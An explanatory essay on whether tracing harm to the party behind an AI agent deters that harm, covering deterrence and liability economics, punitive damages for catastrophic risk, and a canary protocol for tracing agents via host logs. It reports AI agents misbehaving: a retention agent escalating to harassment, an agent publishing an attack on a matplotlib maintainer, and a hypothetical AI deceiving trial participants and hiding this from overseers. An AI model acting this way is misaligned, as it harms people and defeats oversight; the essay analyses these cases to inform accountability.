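# Does after-the-fact attribution deter harm by AI agents?

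## What attribution and deterrence mean when software acts for someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Attribution is the attempt to establish, after an agent harms someone, which agent did it and which person or organisation is responsible for that agent. A court or regulator may then make that party pay. Deterrence means preventing an act by making someone expect a penalty for it. The hope is that companies will run their agents more carefully if they expect investigators to trace harm back to them. Whether they do, and whether their care changes what the agents do, depends on several conditions, some of which hold less well for software than for people.

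### The parties around an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. In most current agents, a large language model does the planning. Written instructions give the agent its role, and tools connect it to email, databases or payment systems. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal). An agent that can only read customer records has a small action-space, however freely it plans.

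*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that instructs a customer-service agent to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. Messages that make customers feel guilty turn out to reduce cancellations, so the agent sends more of them until the campaign amounts to harassment, which nobody at the company asked for.

Suppose the company is a mobile-phone network. The network is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator, which could be the network's own staff or a contractor, configures and runs the agent and holds the account behind it. The developer is the company that trained the model. The model host runs the model on its servers and answers the agent's requests over the internet. Developer and host are often the same company, though some hosts serve models that others trained. A laboratory that runs its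 own agents on its own machines fills all of these roles. Terms vary between sources. IMDA's "deployer" is roughly the operator, while *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) adds an "agent provider", which sells finished agents built on someone else's model.

Each party sees only part of what happens. The customer sees the messages. The host has logs that tie every model request to an account, but Chocron and colleagues point out that it cannot observe what the agent then does in the outside world. The operator controls the instructions and tools that connect the model requests to those actions, but may not want to help.

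### Three questions inside "who did it?"

The question "who did it?" combines three separate ones: which agent acted, why it acted as it did, and who is legally responsible for the act. A similar confusion arose earlier in research on computer intrusions. In *Untangling attribution*, Clark and Landau (2010) argued that the "attribution problem" was really several problems, and they used "attribution" to mean identifying a responsible party rather than assigning a cause.

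Attributing a cyberattack can mean naming a machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party judged ultimately responsible. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses an invented case to show how different these answers can be. A US Defense Department computer is attacked from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. The man controlling that machine is in Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer who complained about the site that was attacked. According to Lin, which answer investigators need depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with it.

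An AI agent may act when no person is operating it. Even which agent acted can be hard to establish, because agents delegate. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one agent handing a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but omits the first agent, which started the job. In an interview for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a single assignment spreading across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the decisions.

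Explaining why an agent acted means finding what caused the action, and the cause can remain unknown even when everything else is clear. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Farrar discusses, told business owners that they could legally take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, but nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain the agent's actions, so reading it is not a reliable way to find the cause.

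The law can clearly settle who is responsible for what software did even when no one has established why the software did it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight, and the airline then refused the refund. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In a passage reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. That reasoning doesn't depend on why the chatbot got the policy wrong.

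That case was easy, with only one company and one website involved. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability through attribution as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. It warns that this principal may be a straw one, a real legal person who fronts for whoever is responsible. Liability law separately determines who pays and whether the victim must prove carelessness.

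Older work on attribution also assumes that somebody intended harm, which fits agents badly. Lin observes that the question of attribution usually arises only after investigators have concluded that harm was intended, so accidents and software faults fall outside it. Chocron and colleagues drop that assumption and cover both malicious operators and benign ones whose agents go wrong, a distinction that matters a great deal for deterrence.

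### How the prospect of a penalty prevents an act

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, treats deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh what they would gain from a crime against what they could lose, and the threat of punishment adds to the possible loss. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin separates three ways punishment can reduce crime. General deterrence works on anyone who might offend and knows about the threat. Specific deterrence works on people who have already been punished. Incapacitation does not depend on changing anyone's mind, because prison physically prevents an offender from committing crimes such as burglary.

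All three have counterparts in the phone network case. Specific deterrence occurs if the network pays damages and then rewrites the agent's instructions. General deterrence occurs if rival networks read about the case and restrict their own agents. This is more valuable because it reaches companies that have harmed no one yet. Incapacitation occurs if the model host closes the operator's account, which stops that deployment.

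An ex-ante control is a measure that works before harm occurs. IMDA describes access controls that limit what an agent may see, use or change. If the messaging system refuses to send any customer more than two messages a week, the agent cannot bombard people through it, whatever penalty its operator expects from a court. Like incapacitation, this limit does not depend on fear of punishment, but it applies before anyone has been harmed.

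Nagin describes specific deterrence and incapacitation as results of a failure to deter in the first place, and the review he cites found that prison, compared with noncustodial sentences, had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it. That finding concerns people in prison and is weak evidence about companies paying damages. His broader conclusion is more relevant to agents: the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows. For an agent's principal, the closest equivalent to apprehension is a successful trace, which is a good reason to take attribution seriously. But the certainty of being caught deters only if being caught has unpleasant consequences. In a field trial Nagin cites on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

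### The chain from harm to precaution

Nagin also notes that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of apprehension, the chance of conviction given apprehension, and so on. The same approach works for agents, with a longer chain. For after-the-fact attribution to prevent a harm, all of the following must hold:

1. Someone would notice the harm.
2. Investigators would trace it to the agent and to the party behind the agent.
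3. The law would assign the cost to a party that can pay it.
4. That party expects this in advance, while it can still change something.
5. It knows of a precaution that would reduce the risk.
6. It takes the precaution.
7. The precaution changes what the agent does.

Noticing, tracing and assigning fix the size of the threat:

expected penalty = P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(made to pay, if traced) × amount paid

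The product shrinks quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent is certain to do $1 million of harm unless the network spends $300,000 on a precaution that would prevent it. Victims notice the harm with probability 0.8, investigators trace noticed harm with probability 0.5, and a court makes the network pay the full sum in half of the traced cases. The expected penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $200,000, so a network that considers only its own costs will skip the precaution. Perfect tracing would double the expected penalty to $400,000, which is more than the precaution costs.

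*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023), on attacks between states, starts from the same multiplication and adds that the victim may be unsure whether an attack happened at all. This doubt is likely to be common with AI agents. For example, a customer who gets a pushy message may never suspect that thousands of others got one too.

Multiplying the probabilities gives only a first approximation. Nagin points out that each stage has bad consequences of its own, so equal changes in two of the probabilities may not deter equally. An arrest can damage someone's standing among friends and employers before any trial. A company that investigators publicly link to a harassment campaign may likewise lose customers even if no court orders it to pay.

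Better tracing raises the expected penalty, but a higher penalty does not prevent harassment if the network does not know how to keep its agent from drifting into it, or if it adds "be polite" to the instructions and the agent's messages do not change. Even if such a network were certain to be caught and to pay full damages, the harm would still happen, and the penalty would only shift the cost from the victim to the network.

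### The one who pays and the one who acts

A person considering a theft both makes the decision and faces prison for it. If they fear prison enough, they can simply not steal. With an AI agent, the software selects the messages and bears no penalty, while the network pays the damages. A threat against the network can therefore change the agent's conduct only if the network acts on the agent, such as by changing its instructions, removing a tool, adding a human check or switching it off.

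The size of the gap depends on what the operator wanted. A fraudster who sets up an agent to run romance scams has chosen the harm and would also bear the punishment. The agent is a tool, and deterrence faces the familiar problem of finding the culprit. In cases of misalignment, at the other extreme, an agent pursues aims or uses means that neither its developer nor its principal wanted. Chocron and colleagues note that agents working over longer periods may derive intermediate goals that their operators never specified. In such cases nobody chose the harm, so a penalty can influence only the earlier choice of whether to deploy the agent and with what safeguards.

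Employers have long been liable for wrongs that their employees chose to commit, but they can pass the threat on because an employee has wages and a job to lose. Gabison and Xian examine AI agents through principal-agent theory, the study of what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another it cannot fully observe. The usual remedies are monitoring, along with rewards and punishments. Gabison and Xian observe that to use rewards and punishments on an AI agent, a principal would have to understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, reports that the people around an agent, and the agents themselves, often treat the owner as the responsible party, but the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. Whether a threat aimed at the agent itself could work is a separate dispute.

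AI agents may be more like dogs than employees. Farrar reports that Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them. Making a dog's owner pay for bites can prevent them even though the dog knows nothing of liability, because owners have leashes and fences and know roughly what these do. The comparison is encouraging only where owners can control their AI agents. The scheme's worst category, "wolves", covers high-risk systems that run without meaningful oversight or an identifiable responsible party, and the medieval response to wolves was to eliminate them.

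### What else attribution is for

Attribution that deters nobody can still be worth having because it can help compensate victims. Compensation needs only the early part of the chain: someone notices the harm, investigators trace it, and a party able to pay has to pay, even if it did not foresee the claim. Business Law Today reports that the Air Canada passenger received about C$650 plus interest and fees, which probably mattered more to him than to the airline's budget for testing chatbots.

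Tracing also helps to stop ongoing harm. Lin notes that victims who cannot identify the source of an attack may struggle to limit the damage. According to Chocron and colleagues, a model host that has found the right account can warn the operator, slow or end the deployment, and preserve evidence. A benign operator may not know what its agent is doing, so it may welcome the warning.

Attribution can also help people learn how to prevent harm. IMDA lists debugging alongside accountability among the purposes of an agent's logs, and attribution leads investigators to the operator who holds the instructions, tool settings and records that any causal explanation has to start from. Investigators may still fail to find an explanation. But if they work out why a retention agent's behavior escalated to harassment and what would have stopped it, the next operator can learn of a precaution that the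 first did not know about, and the threat of damages can give that operator a reason to take it.

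## How an expected penalty changes a principal's precautions

A company that knows of a precaution still has to decide whether to take it, weighing its cost against the damages it might have to pay. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) revived Beccaria and Bentham's eighteenth-century idea that legal penalties can discourage bad conduct by making it less attractive. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) sets out a similar model for accidents. The accident model suits AI agents better than a crime model because it does not assume that anyone wants the harm.

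### The model

Suppose a company spends an amount x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care minimizes this sum, and it often leaves some avoidable risk. In Shavell's example, an accident does 100 of harm. With no care, it happens 15% of the time, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 but lowers the probability only to 8%, for a total of 14.

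Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if reasonable care was taken. A company that always pays under this rule bears both parts of the sum, so by minimising its own costs it also chooses the level of care that is best for society. But companies do not always pay. Let q be the chance that an accident, once it happens, ends with the company paying in full. It combines the chances of noticing the harm, tracing it and winning a claim. The company then minimises

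x + q · p(x)h

A company that pays the full cost of precautions but expects to pay for only a fraction q of the harm its AI agents cause tends to take too little care. If q is 0.3, an extra dollar spent on care has to reduce expected harm by more than about $3.33 for the company to gain. This calculation assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to a certain bill of $10,000.

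### Three levels of oversight

Suppose the phone network's retention agent could do $2 million of harm to customers in the coming year. The network can leave the agent unsupervised, pay someone to review its logs, or have a person approve every risky action before the agent takes it. The figures in the table are invented. The last three columns show the network's own costs, which are oversight plus expected damages.

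| Oversight | Cost | Risk of harm | Expected harm | Network's cost at q = 1 | At q = 0.3 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | **$10,000** |
| Log review | $10,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $50,000 | **$22,000** | $14,000 |
| Human approval | $30,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | **$40,000** | $33,000 | $31,000 |

If the network is certain to pay, human approval is the cheapest option for both the network and society. At q = 0.3, log review is cheapest for the network, and the risk of harm rises from 0.5% to 2%. At q = 0.1, leaving the agent unsupervised is cheapest, and the risk rises to 5%. In both of these cases, the network knows that human approval works but would lose money by paying for it.

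Comparing neighbouring rows gives the switching points. Log review costs $10,000 and cuts expected harm by $60,000, so the network prefers it to no oversight if 60,000q is more than 10,000, or q is above 1/6. Approval costs $20,000 more than log review and cuts expected harm by a further $30,000, so the network prefers it to log review only if q is above 2/3.

Between those two points, better tracing doesn't change the network's precautions. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the network expects to pay three times as much for any accident but still only reviews logs. If q then rises to 0.7, it switches to approval, which cuts the risk by three-quarters. Most companies have more than three options, so their care would usually rise in smaller steps. But some precautions, such as a night shift of reviewers, are all-or-nothing, and a modest improvement in tracing may not be enough to make a company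 adopt one.

A low q can also lead the network to run an agent that should not run at all. Suppose the agent is worth $25,000 a year to the network. Even with the best oversight, it costs society $40,000 a year in care and expected harm, so it should not run. At q = 0.1, running the agent unsupervised causes $100,000 a year in expected harm but costs the network only $10,000, so the network will run it.

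*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a market of companies that deploy agents. Each company decides how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. Running more agents increases the incentive to verify, because the company has more to lose. But as a company's expected liability approaches zero, its spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level. This result comes from a model that assumes companies care only about profit. A company that also cared about preventing harm, or whose customers monitored its conduct, would spend more.

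### Raising damages to make up for missed cases

If companies pay for only some of the harm they do, a court can restore their incentives by awarding higher damages in the cases that reach it. Shavell's rule is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the chance of a suit. If q is 0.5 and the loss is $10,000, damages of $20,000 bring the expected payment back to $10,000. For the phone network at q = 0.3, damages would be about $6.7 million, and human approval would again be its cheapest option. At q = 0.1, damages would have to be $20 million.

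Damages above the victim's loss are usually called punitive, though their purpose here is to correct an incentive. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. By that test, the airline whose chatbot misinformed a passenger should probably have paid no more than the passenger's loss, since he knew whose website he had used. An operator whose agent posts fake reviews under thousands of invented names is a much better candidate for punitive damages.

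Courts will have difficulty estimating q because it depends on cases that never reach them. A judge who sees one harassment claim against the network cannot easily tell whether nine similar campaigns went unnoticed or none did. If the court sets the multiple too high, the network may spend too much on oversight or give up a useful agent, and if it sets the multiple too low, the network will still take too few precautions.

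A company can also change q. Shapira and Zingales (2026) warn in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that heavier sanctions do not reduce a company's incentive to suppress information and may increase it. The network might respond to multiplied damages by deleting its agent's logs early. If that lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1, a multiplier set for 0.3 would leave its expected payment at a third of the harm. A multiplier therefore works best where the company has little control over the evidence. How much control operators have over evidence about their agents is part of the tracing problem.

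### When the principal cannot pay

A company may avoid paying damages because nobody catches it or because it lacks the money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers treated these two problems as interchangeable, and propose separating them. The distinction matters for policy because multiplying damages helps only with the first problem.

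A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such a party treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to them. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one.

Suppose that a contractor with $500,000 in assets runs the retention agent and is certain to be caught. It can lose at most $500,000 if the agent does $2 million of harm. Its expected cost is $25,000 with no oversight, $20,000 with log review (including $10,000 for the review itself), and $32,500 with human approval. Log review is the cheapest option, as it was at q = 0.3, even though tracing is now perfect. Human approval becomes cheapest only if the contractor has more than about $1.33 million in assets, and no oversight is cheapest if it has less than about $333,000.

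When tracing is unreliable and a company's assets are limited, its expected payment for an accident is q multiplied by either the damages or its assets, whichever is smaller. A company therefore needs more assets for a damages multiplier to work when tracing is less likely. The contractor would need about $4.4 million before multiplied damages could make it choose approval at q = 0.3, and about $13.3 million at q = 0.1. Multiplying damages has no effect on a company with exactly $2 million, because it can pay for the harm only once.

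Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the possible harm is large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility has the least incentive to take precautions that mainly prevent the worst accidents, such as adding an extra concrete shell around the reactor. Similarly, a developer with billions in assets has ample reason to prevent its agents from leaking customer records, but its incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over is much weaker relative to the harm.

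Negligence rules reduce the problem somewhat. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. If courts treated human approval as the standard of reasonable care, the contractor would choose approval once its assets passed $1 million instead of $1.33 million. The advantage disappears if courts do not know what reasonable oversight of an agent looks like.

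Shavell points out that a firm can also make itself judgment-proof by transferring assets to a holding company. Once it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would in effect end the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure, and at least one international oil company reportedly began placing legal title to some of its oil elsewhere. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with little money, if the law protected the parent's assets from claims against the subsidiary.

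Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Legislators can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions.

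### Damages for catastrophes that did not happen

The judgment-proof problem is worst for the largest harms. No company could pay for an AI disaster that killed a million people, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, calls these risks uninsurable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he says that current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. He proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks earlier, when their systems do smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

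In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which would be split among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

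Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk. C_P is the plaintiff's own harm and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct, so C_P/C_T is the plaintiff's share. E_P is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. E_P is 1 if measures that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this elasticity across all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial every plaintiff has the same injury, so E_P/E_A is 1 and the formula gives $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million.

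The proposal's main attraction is that the government does not have to know which precautions work. A developer that expects to pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for precautions itself, or to delay a release until better ones exist. Weil thinks prescriptive rules cannot do this well as long as even the leading laboratories do not know how to make very capable systems safe.

A serious weakness is that near misses may be rare. The clinical-trial award covers the full $2 billion of expected harm only if the near miss was bound to happen. If the company had expected just a 10% chance of one, it would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the harm it was risking. The formula can correct for this if C_T means the compensable harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. But the total award then rises to $20 billion, twice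 the largest insurance policies that Weil mentions, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

Very bad outcomes cause the same difficulty even when their probability is tiny. Weil suggests that a developer whose system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, mentions that US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the developer would owe $80 billion. A few of the largest companies could perhaps pay that, but a start-up training a dangerous model could not.

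Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if companies expect few warning shots, his term for these near misses. Comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, raise a related worry that liability might deter only the small incidents. A developer could train its systems to stop making small, visible mistakes without making a catastrophe any less likely, and everyone would lose the warning. Weil agrees and relies on the elasticity term to limit this danger, since it reduces the award for injuries that a company can prevent without reducing the larger risk. That helps only if courts can estimate the elasticities, which Weil lists among the harder quantities to estimate. For N, he suggests using tests of what a model can do and is inclined to do, which would give a lower bound because nobody can test every way a disaster could happen.

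Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. US courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer. Courts have also been reluctant to award a high multiple of compensatory damages because of due process concerns. In the clinical-trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these doctrines, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. A statute could also announce the rule before the first case, which matters because companies have to expect the liability when they decide what to train and deploy.

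Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the threat would change much even if it were legal. Trout argues that smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the correlation would be ad hoc and highly variable. Given such an unclear signal, a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. He adds that juries can be quite inaccurate without distorting the incentive, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. Shavell's accident model supports this point, because damages that are right on average give a risk-neutral company the right incentive. But experts disagree deeply about how likely an AI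 catastrophe is, and if most of them are wrong in the same direction, the errors will not average out.

Trout proposes instead that developers pay a mandatory fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts' risk estimates, and that the government cover uninsurable losses. Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it would not depend on a near miss or a successful lawsuit, though it would still depend on estimating the risk.

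Weil's wider programme includes punitive damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's notice for his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Geistfeld (2026) has since raised another objection to the programme in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, arguing that strict enterprise liability could make insurance against injury so expensive that it would hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

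### Certainty and severity

In the basic model only the expected payment matters, so doubling the chance of paying has the same effect as doubling the damages. If a company dislikes risk, doubling the damages should have the larger effect. Shavell notes that a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability deters a risk-averse party more than a certain bill of $10,000.

Studies consistently find that police presence deters crime, whether police departments hire more officers or deploy them differently, according to Nagin's 2013 review. But studies find that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. One possible reason is that the added years come at the end of the sentence, so a person deciding whether to commit a robbery today may barely consider the difference between leaving prison in 15 years and leaving in 20.

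These findings do not apply directly to companies. A phone network has lawyers who can estimate its exposure, it can spread a loss among shareholders, and larger damages are not much like longer prison sentences. But limited assets are a separate reason to prefer more certain penalties to larger ones. Suppose a company has $2 million in assets, its agent could do $2 million of harm, and q = 0.3. Tripling the damages leaves its expected payment for an accident at $600,000, because it cannot pay more than its assets. Perfect tracing raises that payment to $2 million. For companies that could not pay much more than the harm they cause, investment in tracing is therefore likely to achieve more than heavier penalties.

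### Evidence from companies

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, reports that empirical studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, in which companies that can't pay full damages take less care, and that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes. The effect is indirect evidence that liability changes how much care companies take. If companies ignored the prospect of damages, their ability to pay would not affect their conduct.

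However, Shapira and Zingales cite a 1992 survey by Dewees and Trebilcock, which found that the threat of lawsuits was particularly poor at deterring companies from environmental harm. Their own study of the chemical company DuPont helps explain why. It draws on thousands of internal documents that emerged in litigation, so it shows what managers knew when they made their decisions.

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and released it into the air, ground and drinking water of nearby communities between 1951 and 2013. By 1984 people inside the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they learned that it had reached local water supplies. Executives met and considered giving up PFOA or taking measures to reduce the pollution, but they chose to continue without those measures, and the company doubled production.

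DuPont knew about the legal danger of PFOA, which its own staff called the company's "number one legal issue". Shapira and Zingales calculated the present value of each option and found that, even if the executives had correctly foreseen a billion-dollar sanction, polluting without any abatement could still have been the most profitable choice if they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. The documents do not show what probability the executives assumed. Shapira and Zingales doubt it was much above 19%, because DuPont was eventually held to account only through a combination of unlikely events.

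Delay was a large part of the problem. DuPont began paying significant sanctions 33 years after the 1984 decision, and Shapira and Zingales calculate that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, even if the phone network were certain to pay $2 million for any harm its agent did, a payment delay of just under six years would lead the network to choose log review over human approval. With a delay of about 26 years, it would stop reviewing logs too.

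The delay also protected the individuals who made the decision. By the time news about PFOA began to surface, the relevant managers from the 1980s had died or retired, or they went unmentioned in the press coverage. Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Harms from AI agents could be of either kind. Customers flooded with abusive messages will complain within days, but people who receive slightly bad pension advice from an agent may not find out for decades.

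The study covers only DuPont and does not measure how often companies behave this way. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because conventional theory would predict good behavior from a rich, long-established company that cared about its reputation. The case is therefore a reason for caution about relying on a large AI developer's reputation, though a developer whose agents' mistakes become public quickly would face different incentives.

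Legal reforms can restore some of the deterrence lost to delay. Shapira and Zingales propose, among other reforms, redesigning the rules on prejudgment interest, which a defendant owes for the period before the court's decision. If interest ran from the date of the harm at the company's own discount rate, delay would no longer reduce the penalty's present value. The penalty would still do little to deter a manager who expects to retire before the company pays.

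## Tracing a harmful act to the party behind the agent

A delayed penalty deters less than an immediate one, and an operator nobody can find has little reason to expect any penalty. The chance q that a company pays for harm cannot be higher than the chance somebody traces the harm to it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, uses the term "thin identity" for the connection between an AI system's actions and particular human beings. Without that connection, a court cannot assess negligence because it does not know whose conduct to examine.

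### From the act to a legal person

Tracing a harmful act by an agent that uses a hosted model takes four steps. Investigators first look for the agent instance that did it, meaning one running copy with its own instructions and history. They then have to find the session on the host's servers in which the model planned the act, the account that opened the session, and the person or company behind the account.

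| Step | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Act to agent instance | Messages, user accounts, network traffic | The victim and the platform where the harm happened |
| Instance to model session | Text that the agent read, and when it read it | The victim has the text, and the host has the sessions |
| Session to account | Logs that tie each model request to an account | The model host |
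| Account to legal person | Payment details, identity documents, company records | The host, banks and public registries |

The second step is usually the hardest. Chocron and colleagues explain that a victim's evidence doesn't identify the host or the session, and a host that receives a complaint has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, faced this problem in 2026, when it contained an intrusion before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

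An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who is behind it. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", and asks whether investigators should conclude that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the attack. Any program can use that name. Even if the name is accurate, it identifies a model that many customers use.

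Investigators can often complete all four steps with existing methods. Chocron and colleagues accept that platform records, payment trails and court orders are enough to trace an individual incident. They are concerned about the number of incidents investigators can handle, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, and a single operator can run many agents at once. Deterrence depends on the share of all incidents that investigators trace, which may be small even if they could solve any one given enough time.

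### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task the project had labelled a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project required contributions to come from people, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh that it had published on its own blog.

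Shambaugh describes his investigation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent instance was easy to find because it had a named account on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, and identified itself as running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. It was publicly active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. But no operator's name appeared in the activity records. He asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove they controlled it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. This proof would not have revealed their identity.

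The operator did come forward but remained anonymous. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it, and that most of their messages to the agent were a few words long. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards. The Shamblog reports that Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

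The operator's statement did not settle why the agent attacked Shambaugh. He estimated a 75% chance that it acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He made these estimates without access to the agent's private logs.

The harm in this case was public, the victim had technical skills, and the story attracted wide attention, all of which should have helped an investigation. Most victims will have fewer of these advantages. The operator was also not especially sophisticated. Isolating an agent from personal data is sensible security practice, and it happened to make the operator hard to find.

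### Searching the host's logs for a planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect what the victim sees with what the host has in its logs. Their protocol has four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. That party places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and records when the agent reads it.
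2. The authorised party sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating model host.
3. Each host searches the inputs of every session that was active in that window.
4. The host produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can then act against the account itself or give the authorities information through a legal process.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented case number in a support message. Some agents summarise or transcribe what they read before sending it to the model, which can alter or drop the string. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each property is common, so the investigators choose several at random, and the host looks for sessions that contain most of them.

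Planting the signal is straightforward if the agent answers messages. If the agent decides for itself whom to contact, investigators have to predict where it will go next and leave the signal there. If they predict wrongly, they find nothing, but they do not implicate anyone else.

The protocol could sometimes work even if the harmful act is over before anyone investigates, because any sufficiently long passage that the agent read can serve as a canary if no other session in the window contains it. For example, an email that a victim sent to the agent last week might be enough if the host still has the log.

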